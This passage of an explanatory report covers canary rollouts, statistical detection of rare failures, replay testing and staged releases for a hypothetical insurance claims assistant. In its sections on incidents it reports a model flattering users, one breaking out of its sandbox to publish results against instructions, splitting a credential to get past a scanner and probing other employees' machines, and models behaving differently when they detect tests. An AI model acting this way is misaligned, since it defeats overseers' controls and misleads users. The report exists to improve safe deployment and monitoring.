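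The GDPR would apply to the insurance assistant even if its model were anonymous, because the assistant reads customers' records whenever it answers. The opinion also has a rule much like the "above and beyond" test for payment cards. A company that relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal ground for using personal data may add measures that reduce the effect on individuals, but it should not confuse these with measures the GDPR already requires.

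The EDPB has since drafted broader guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation on 7 July. Comments are due by 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that, under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it. By that reasoning, the answer about the house fire might be anonymous to a reader in another country but hardly to the people on the teacher's street.

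## Canary rollouts and how much they can detect

An update to the insurance assistant's model may introduce faults that neither the rate limits nor the PII filter would stop, such as wrong advice about deadlines. A canary rollout gives the provider a chance to notice them while only a few claimants are using the new version. This works well for common faults, but a rare one may take months to appear even once. The usual test for a canary is also easiest to pass when there is little data.

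### The procedure

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook on running large online services, defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change and an evaluation that helps decide whether to continue. The part of the service that receives the change is called the canary, after the birds miners once carried underground to warn them of poisonous gas, and the rest is the control. New software and new settings trigger most of Google's incidents. Tests never cover every case, so some faults appear only with real traffic.

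For the insurance assistant, the steps would be as follows:

1. The provider moves 1% of claimants, picked at random from every insurer, to the new version.
2. It keeps a comparison group on the old version over the same days.
3. It writes down the metrics, the results that would stop the release, and how long the canary will run.
4. It observes both groups for that long.
5. It widens the release if the new version passes, or moves everyone back to the old version if it fails.

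The provider should assign each claimant, rather than each question, to either the canary or the control. Google warns that an answer from the canary can change a user's next request, which may then go to the control. This happens constantly in a chat, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one.

The two groups have to run at the same time. If the provider compared this week's new version with last week's old one, a storm could change the questions and make a good update look bad. The provider also has to count errors separately for each version. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which is easy to overlook.

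Both groups should also use the same serving software. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran identical copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 prompts under different serving setups. Processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the model's top choice for the next token on 1% of prompts. A different implementation of the attention calculation changed it on 8%. These changes mostly affected prompts on which two tokens were almost tied, so average scores hid them. A canary with 1% of the traffic may well run in smaller batches than the control, and the provider could mistake the effect of batch size for an effect of the update. Running the old version on an equally small group would avoid this.

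Google advises choosing a few metrics that clearly indicate trouble for users, perhaps no more than a dozen. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices for an ordinary website, but they don't reveal wrong answers. A claimant can receive a wrong answer about a deadline as quickly as a right one, and without any failed request. The provider therefore needs metrics that depend on content, such as how often claims handlers correct an answer, how often claimants complain, and how many errors staff find in a random sample. More metrics mean more false alarms. If a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing each of 12 unrelated metrics, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one.

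*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the decision. The service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It needed at least five minutes of data, and it passed or failed each canary depending on whether it was meaningfully worse than the control. A 1% canary of the insurance assistant would produce about seven answers in five minutes.

Some users ignored a failure and released a broken version anyway. The service also used past results to work out what was normal, so a dangerous change would eventually pass if somebody kept retrying it. This is a good reason to fix the stopping rules in advance and to decide who may override them. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more incidents among groups that didn't use it. They also say its effect is very hard to measure,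 and the groups that adopted it may have been more careful to begin with.

Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives a rule of thumb for widening a release: 0.1% of traffic on the first day, 1% on the second, 10% on the third and all traffic on the fourth. It calls a canary "structured user acceptance" and not really a test, because a canary only exposes the new version to live traffic and doesn't always catch new faults.

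Most faults grow in proportion to traffic, but some grow faster because one request damages data that later requests use. If the assistant writes a wrong date into claim files, later answers about those claims may be wrong too, even from the old version. Rolling back won't correct the files, nor will it undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a stranger. When Google calculates the harm from a bad canary, it counts failed requests and explicitly leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

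### Shadow runs, A/B tests and canary strings

In a shadow run, which Google calls traffic teeing, the server sends a copy of each request to the new version but doesn't show the new version's answer to the claimant. The provider can therefore copy all the traffic and collect 200,000 new answers a day, at roughly twice the computing cost.

The drawback is that claimants never see the new version's answers, so they can't complain about them, and their follow-up questions respond to the old version's answers. The provider also has to disable or simulate any tools, since a shadow version that could make payments might pay a claim twice.

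Google describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, because both compare two groups. But a company usually runs an A/B test to find out which version works better for its users or its business, and a canary to find out whether a version it already wants to release does any harm.

A canary string, which is unrelated to canary rollouts, is a unique sequence of characters that researchers put in a dataset, often a set of test questions. AI developers can search for the string to keep the dataset out of their training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably been trained on the dataset.

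### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose the new version does something harmful in a proportion p of its answers. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, the same formula as for repeated attempts to extract data. A 1% canary of the insurance assistant gives 2,000 answers a day, or 14,000 a week. The table shows what a canary of this size can detect.

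| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in a week | Time for a 95% chance | Occurrences after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 4 hours | 2,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1.5 days | 200 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75% | 15 days | 20 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | 150 days | 2 a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 4 years | 1 every 5 days |

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers would probably go undetected during a week's canary, then harm about two people a day once the system was fully released. Google's four-day schedule would do little better, with a 20% chance of revealing the behaviour in the 22,200 answers produced before full release.

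A 10% canary would shorten the 150 days to 15, but it would expose ten times as many people each day. A canary of any size reveals a harm only after it has happened to somebody. A shadow run of all the traffic would have a 95% chance of producing the behaviour within a day and a half, without harming anyone.

If the week passes without an occurrence, the provider can calculate how common the behaviour might still be. The chance of seeing nothing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

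**p = 3 ÷ n**

By the statistical rule of three, if the behaviour does not occur in 14,000 answers, the provider can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 1 in 4,700. At that rate, it would still occur 43 times a day after full release.

These figures assume that the provider recognises the behaviour every time it occurs. If a detector has recall r, the provider should replace p with r × p. At 50% recall, the 150 days become 300, and a week without a detection rules out only rates above about 1 in 2,300.

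The PII filter's recall also limits how well the controls work together. If the provider uses the same filter to block disclosures and to count them, the canary can't detect the disclosures that the filter misses, which are the ones that reach claimants. Staff would have to look for them in a sample of the answers that passed the filter.

### Comparing two error rates

Often the provider wants to know whether the new version makes an existing error more often. Suppose 1% of the old version's answers are wrong, and the provider wants to notice a rise to 1.5%. It uses a 5% two-sided test, so two equally good versions would appear to differ one time in 20. It also wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real. With two groups of equal size, each needs about

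**7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This comes to about 7,700, which the canary reaches in just under four days. Somebody also has to mark the answers. At a minute each, marking both groups would take about 257 hours.

A large increase is much easier to notice. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, about 280 answers in each group would be enough, and the canary would collect them within four hours. Rare errors require far more answers. Noticing a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would require about 235,000 in each group, which would take 118 days to collect.

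The 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the provider runs the test once, at the planned time. If the provider tests every day and acts on the first significant difference, it will get more false alarms.

### Answers from the same tenant

All these calculations treat answers as independent. But one insurer's answers share its policy wording, its document templates and often its language, so a fault that affects one of them is likely to affect others.

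Suppose five of the fifty insurers use a scanned form that the new version misreads. If the provider runs the canary at one randomly chosen insurer, it will miss the fault 90% of the time, whether it collects 2,000 answers or 200,000. If it runs the canary at five randomly chosen insurers, it will miss the fault 58% of the time.

If the provider spreads the canary over all fifty insurers, some of its answers will come from the five with the fault. But each insurer then contributes only 40 answers a day. To detect that one insurer's error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, the provider would need about 2,300 of that insurer's answers in each group, which would take 58 days.

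Answers from the same insurer also carry less information than the same number of unrelated answers. Statisticians adjust for this with

**effective number of answers = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

where m is the number of answers from each insurer and ρ is the correlation between them. In a week, the canary collects 280 answers from each insurer. If ρ is only 0.01, the 14,000 answers are worth about 3,700 independent ones, and the limit from the rule of three rises from 1 in 4,700 to roughly 1 in 1,200. A comparison between versions suffers less if both versions serve every insurer, because an insurer's peculiarities then affect both groups.

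### Forecasting rare behaviours

The provider can learn more before exposing anyone. Safety tests usually ask a model each question once or a few times and count the bad answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimated the probability that each question would produce a bad answer, even if it hadn't done so yet. If the questions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad answer is

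**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>)**

Much of the risk often comes from a few questions with unusually high probabilities. Researchers found that the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases, and that each tenfold increase in questions multiplies the logarithm of that probability by about the same factor.

For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in questions, it will be about 1.8 for the riskiest question in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. A provider that tested only 1,000 questions could therefore predict a serious problem that it had never seen.

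Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but their margin of error is wide.

The method also assumes that later questions are of the same kind as the tested ones, but real users change what they ask. The researchers forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, but a year of the insurance assistant's traffic is over 5,000 times as large as a week's canary.

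Estimating very small probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it gave 10,000 answers to each.

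To reduce the number of samples, they used a steering vector to make a less safe version of each model. They sampled answers from that version and gave each harmful one a weight:

**weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model**

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those 50. The estimated rate for the original is 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. The researchers' estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

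A provider can use this technique without understanding why the model gives harmful answers, but the technique requires access to the model's activations, which an insurer with only API access lacks. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

### Replaying past conversations

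In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a method that works like a shadow run on old conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

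In cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 (92%). OpenAI's existing tests for prohibited content, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

Replay was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was on cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one.

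Replay reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test. A separate model classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

With about 700,000 answers, Williams and colleagues expected to find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 answers (0.00286%). This assumes that their audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The insurance assistant produces that many answers in three and a half days, but a canary receiving 1% of its traffic would take 350 days. At full traffic, a behaviour just below the threshold would still occur nearly six times a day. The researchers acknowledge that the replay would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

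The ChatGPT data excluded Enterprise customers, API use and conversations with attached files. The insurance assistant serves businesses, and many of the questions it receives come with documents, so the provider would have to validate the method on its own traffic. The provider would also need a legal basis for reusing claimants' records.

Conversations with tool use are harder to replay because the tools' results depend on outside systems. In a separate experiment with coding sessions, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When they asked another model to tell a real session from a simulated one, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

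### Certifying that no group gets worse

A new version can perform better on average but worse for one insurer. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, propose testing it on every "slice" of the traffic, such as one insurer or one language. The provider releases the new version only if it can show that performance has not dropped by more than a set tolerance on any slice, and otherwise keeps the old version.

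Canaries usually follow a no-detected-harm rule, under which the provider releases the new version unless a test finds significant harm. For example, one check listed by Davidovič and Beyer passes a canary if its crash rate is not significantly greater than the control's. Under a non-inferiority rule, by contrast, the provider releases the new version only if the test rules out a loss larger than the tolerance. When data are scarce, almost any update passes the no-detected-harm rule, but hardly any pass the non-inferiority rule.

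Zhang and colleagues simulated testing an update on 32 slices of 512 examples each. On one slice, the update lost 0.022, slightly more than the tolerance of 0.02. The no-detected-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule. Those releases were barely harmful. But in another example, the loss was four times the tolerance, and the no-detected-harm rule would still release the update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

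The provider also has to choose its candidate before the final test and use new examples for that test. In a simulation with 100 slightly harmful candidates, a provider that tested them all and released any that passed would have released at least one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3%.

The main obstacle is the amount of data required. In the only experiments with real data, the researchers updated small models that recognise handwritten digits. They had to keep the old model in every run, even when the update had improved average accuracy. Their tolerance was three percentage points, but they had only 35 to 37 test examples for each digit, and their general formula gives a margin of error of about 41 points for a sample that small.

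The same formula gives a rough estimate for the insurance assistant. Suppose the new version is exactly as good as the old one, and the provider wants an 80% chance of certifying it for all fifty insurers with a tolerance of three points. The provider would need about 37,000 questions from each insurer, though the formula is cautious and a sharper test might need fewer. A 1% canary collects 40 answers a day from each insurer, so reaching 37,000 would take about two and a half years.

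The provider could instead replay about nine days of past questions through both versions. This would also suit the method better, because the method compares the two versions on the same questions. But in practice another model would have to mark 3.7 million answers, and its mistakes would affect the result.

Even certified updates can make the service worse over time. If each of ten updates loses three points and the provider compares each one only with the version before it, the assistant can lose 30 points without failing a test. Comparing every update with the same fixed version would prevent this.

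## Canary and staged releases of AI models in practice

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company then released the update to everyone, but began rolling it back three days later. The metrics used in the trial could not detect the problem.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update.

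| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, a different problem |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the update |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update despite a few testers' unease, because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

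A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests rely partly on the same ratings. If a model is trained to win approval, higher approval may mean better answers or just more flattering ones. Testing with more users would have measured the increase more precisely without showing which of these caused it.

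Some of the harm also takes time to appear. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An insurance assistant that told every claimant her case looked strong would get excellent ratings until the insurers made their decisions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Google's four-day schedule, the release would not have reached all of them until Sunday, though a smaller release would also have produced fewer complaints to learn from.

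OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests. Its early assessment was that several changes had looked beneficial separately but may have caused the fault together, so a provider also needs to test the combined version.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

Anthropic's models gave worse answers for several weeks in August and September 2025, though nobody had meant to change them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

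| Fault | Began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A code change exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The model sometimes lost its most probable next token |

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and releases changes to small canary groups first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic lacked a sensitive measure of answer quality on live traffic.

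The first fault also grew after its release. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A canary in early August could have measured only the initial 0.8%. The harm was uneven, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misdirected message. On Amazon's cloud, the share of misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18%.

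A workaround that Anthropic introduced in December 2024 for a related error had been hiding the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause of that error. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug could behave differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

Users had reported problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints and had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. It didn't start investigating until late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The provider of the insurance assistant would face the same conflict, since masking and deleting logs protects claimants but makes faults harder to trace.

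Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. Interpretability evidence about the model would not have revealed these faults, because they were in the surrounding software.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI found serious faults in a model that could work alone for very long periods. Only OpenAI staff had access to the model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed.

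In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results.

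In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Checks on individual actions can miss such a plan because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made these changes before restoring it:

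- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model further, partly to remember instructions over long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users better ways to inspect what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of these, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.

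OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure, because the replay used situations in which OpenAI had already seen failures. OpenAI also gave no counts, so outsiders can't calculate the monitor's recall. The limited release still worked, because people examined the model's actions closely and had the authority to stop it.

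### The restricted launches of 2026

Providers also restrict access to prevent misuse. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most advanced model at the time, to roughly 20 customers. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the US government requested the restriction. The government approved each customer individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). On 30 September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives safety as the reason.

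These launches are examples of staged access, the release of a model to chosen groups one after another. A canary needs a comparison group, which staged access may lack. Twenty approved organisations are not a random sample of a model's eventual users, and they probably have more expertise than most users and less reason to misuse the model.

Suppose the insurance assistant's provider offered a new version first to the three insurers with the largest compliance departments. Their staff might catch errors that claimants elsewhere would believe, and their documents might be unusually tidy, so the provider would learn little about the error rate at the other 47 insurers. A restricted launch can't show how common faults are, but skilled partners may still find serious ones that ordinary users would miss.

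The security case for restricting access holds even if the users given access aren't a representative sample. US officials want to identify threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before a powerful model is widely available, according to a Reuters report on TechCentral. Their concern grew after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol's largest gains were also in cybersecurity. An ordinary canary would reveal this danger only through a real attack, and the attacker would still know about the flaws after the model was rolled back.

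OpenAI agreed to the restriction but argued that government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default". It objected that the process keeps its best tools from users, developers, businesses and the cybersecurity professionals who could use the model for defence. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

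OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. However, OpenAI acknowledged that unforeseen risks could arise, especially if someone combined Sol with other tools.

The process had changed quickly since early June, when President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. Quartz (2026) describes the approved list of customers as going beyond that framework. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Such an evaluation can measure a dangerous ability directly, so the case for testing before release is stronger than the case for having officials choose each customer.

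### Why agents are harder

An agent can do harm that appears long after its canary has ended. For example, if the insurance assistant were allowed to edit claim files and entered a wrong payment date, nobody might notice until the payment failed to arrive a month later. A provider that ran a one-week canary would have released the new version to everyone by then.

Some actions also cannot be reversed. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry that its model had published on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a competitor's model.

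Several proposals restrict what an agent may do as well as how much traffic it receives. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may act alone only when its action is reversible, such as isolating an email. A person must approve permanent actions, such as wiping data. The agent must also prepare a script to reverse each action it proposes.

Even a well-prepared rollback can cause new errors, because an agent may prepare a tool call under one version of a tool and send it after the provider has restored another. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) tested this with real software. A newer version of a database tool rejected a command that violated its read-only setting, but the older version carried it out and changed the database in all five trials. In a GitHub test, a call that would have created a private repository under the newer version created a public one under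 the older version. When the researchers tied the GitHub call to the version the agent had prepared it for, the system sent no request. A provider that rolls back an agent's tools should therefore cancel pending calls.

Companies already use canaries for simpler agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes releasing new versions to 1–5% of traffic while monitoring error rates and how often the agent hands a customer to a person, which it does when it has low confidence or can't find the data it needs. Releasing to a small share of traffic limits how many customers are affected, but not how much damage a single action can do.

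Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes limits on the tools an agent can use, the number of tool calls, the data it can reach and the time it can run. He considers a traffic split potentially enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For one that changes records, he suggests a shadow run or human approval. The insurance provider could apply his proposal in these steps:

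1. The new agent suggests changes to claim files, but the server carries out none of them.
2. Claims handlers approve or reject each change.
3. The agent edits the notes for 1% of claimants by itself but can't make payments.
4. The provider extends the agent's permissions one at a time.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer services, similarly recommends giving an agent more authority only after repeated evidence from shadow and canary runs. The agent should return to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or if the monitoring coverage changes. Coverage matters because a low error count means little if the monitoring no longer detects some errors.

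An agent can change without a new model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), another survey, lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval rules as possible parts of a release. Under that definition, letting the insurance assistant send emails would require a staged release even if its model stayed the same.

### Updates that an agent proposes itself

Some agents rewrite their own prompts, memories or tools. Lonkar would freeze each proposed update and test it on new examples before any canary. An update passes only if it improves at least one chosen objective by a meaningful amount, keeps every protected ability within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version, and satisfies rules such as limits on data access. The agent can't change itself again during the canary, because the provider would then be observing a version it hadn't tested.

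A language model often marks the answers in such tests, and it may favour the style of the new version. Lonkar corrects for this by having a more trusted procedure, such as human review, score a separate sample:

**supported gain = measured gain − sampling margin − highest plausible bias of the marker**

Suppose an update makes the agent 0.10 worse on a scale from 0 to 1, but the marker overrates the updated agent by 0.25. The measured result is a gain of 0.15, above a required gain of 0.05. Lonkar simulated this case with 3,000 series of ten updates each. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 series without the correction and in none with it.

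The correction depends on a representative sample. When the bias was 0.05 in the separate sample instead of the true 0.25, harmful updates passed in all 3,000 series. The correction also requires a lot of testing. In one of Lonkar's examples, the first update needs about 85,000 test cases for each metric, and the trusted procedure must compare both versions on about 68,000 of them. At a minute per comparison, human reviewers would need more than 1,100 hours.

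Lonkar tested only the statistics and says a study with a real agent is still necessary. His guarantee also doesn't cover the canary, which needs its own stopping rules.

### Rollback when conditions change

A rollback only helps if the old version is still good. If a new law shortens the deadline for claims, the old version of the insurance assistant will give the wrong deadline until somebody updates it. This kind of change in the correct answers to the same questions is called concept drift.

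Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a system that could retrain a model, alert a person or restore the old version. They used conventional classifiers, not language models or agents, on eight real data streams and five made by adding drift or corrupted data to real ones. A retrained model first handled one case in five, then all of them while the old model stayed available. The system kept the new model only if there was enough evidence that it was better.

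The researchers counted correct predictions and subtracted penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. They then removed the canary, which also removed every rollback. When the penalty for retraining equalled that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams, worsened it on one and left one unchanged. The table gives four examples, with percentages calculated from the researchers' results.

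| Data | Retrainings with the canary | Retrainings without it | Effect of removing the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flights | 20 | 24 | +5.9% |
| Forest types | 61 | 99 | +3.8% |
| Weather | 2 | 2 | +1.3% |
| Weather with added recurring drift | 3 | 3 | −2.6% |

The canary rejected or delayed many updates that would have helped. It was also slow, because the correct answers needed to judge each prediction arrived 800 cases later. Detecting a change, retraining and completing both canary stages took about 6,400 cases, including 3,700 for the canary. If conditions changed again within those 6,400 cases, the update was out of date before its full release.

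Sadeghian and colleagues had expected rollback to be especially useful when faulty data had damaged a retrained model. On the data stream designed to test this, the system rolled back after the corruption in 22 of 30 runs, but in every run it did worse than a simpler policy that retrained whenever it detected a change. This may be partly because the system retrained on fewer examples.

The full system did not show the expected overall advantage, but it did better when the cost of retraining, measured in wrong predictions, was high. On four streams, it beat three simpler policies at once (retraining after each detected change, retraining on a schedule and never retraining) within certain ranges of that cost. The lowest range started at about 41 wrong predictions.

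Lonkar's proposal treats the old version as the safe choice whenever the evidence is unclear, and these results are a reason not to. They don't show that a high-risk service should do without canaries, because the researchers treated every wrong prediction as equally harmful. In the insurance assistant, one disclosed diagnosis may do more harm than hundreds of small errors, so a canary that prevents it could be justified even if it delays many improvements. The provider would also need a third option for questions about the new deadline, such as sending them to claims handlers until a corrected version has passed.

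## Whether outside controls can make up for a poorly understood model

The provider of the insurance assistant wants to launch despite the gaps in its interpretability report, so it has to argue that its quotas, PII filter and canary rollouts make up for the missing evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some controls act on a model's outputs, or on how many people those outputs reach, whatever happens inside the model.
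2. A company can measure the effect of these controls without knowing why the model produces a harmful output.
3. The company can use them to bring the remaining harm within a stated tolerance.
4. So it may use the model within the limits that the controls set.

The first three statements are true for some harms and false for others, and the fourth needs further assumptions.

### Controls that work whatever the cause

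The first premise is easiest to defend for a quota. Suppose the server lets the model read only one customer's records for each answer, and the insurer has a quota of 6,000 answers a day. The insurer can then prove, without knowing anything about the model, that the answers expose at most 6,000 customers a day, even if every answer is a leak.

But no insurer would accept 6,000 disclosures a day, so the provider would rather quote a measured rate. In the earlier example, five of 200,000 daily answers disclosed personal data, or 1 in 40,000. At that rate, an insurer that used its full quota would see about one disclosure a week, which it might tolerate. The guaranteed limit is 40,000 times as high, and only evidence about the model's behaviour can justify relying on the lower figure.

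The PII filter also checks every answer, whatever caused it, but Ahrend and colleagues found that how much a filter catches depends on the model. This matters when the provider combines the two as layers of protection. If the model discloses data in 1 answer in 1,000 and the filter misses 5% of disclosures, multiplying the two rates gives one leak per 20,000 answers. But if half the disclosures come from pasted Polish hospital letters, and the filter misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest, it misses 42.5% overall, and about 1 answer in 2,350 leaks data. The filter adds much less protection than its test score suggests because it does badly on the same letters as the model.

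A capable model may also find a way around a control. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner, so a scanner that stops accidental leaks may not stop a model that is working towards a goal.

The provider can reply that it should rely on controls the model cannot affect, such as quotas and access rights that a separate server enforces. This defends the first premise, but a quota high enough for normal use still allows thousands of harmful answers.

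### Measuring an effect without explaining it

The second premise has good support from medicine. People took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. By comparing patients who take a drug with patients who don't, a clinical trial can show whether the drug works even if nobody can explain how. Engineers also rely on measured performance. For example, they fire birds into a jet engine to find out whether it can withstand a bird strike.

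The provider can test its filter in the same way, without knowing why the model discloses personal data. If it puts 1,000 known disclosures through the filter and the filter catches 950, recall is 95%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

One objection is that tests cover only the failures somebody thought to test for. Medicine has the same problem. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. The company had not tested whether the drug could harm a foetus, and did not withdraw it in West Germany until 1961. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy when it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

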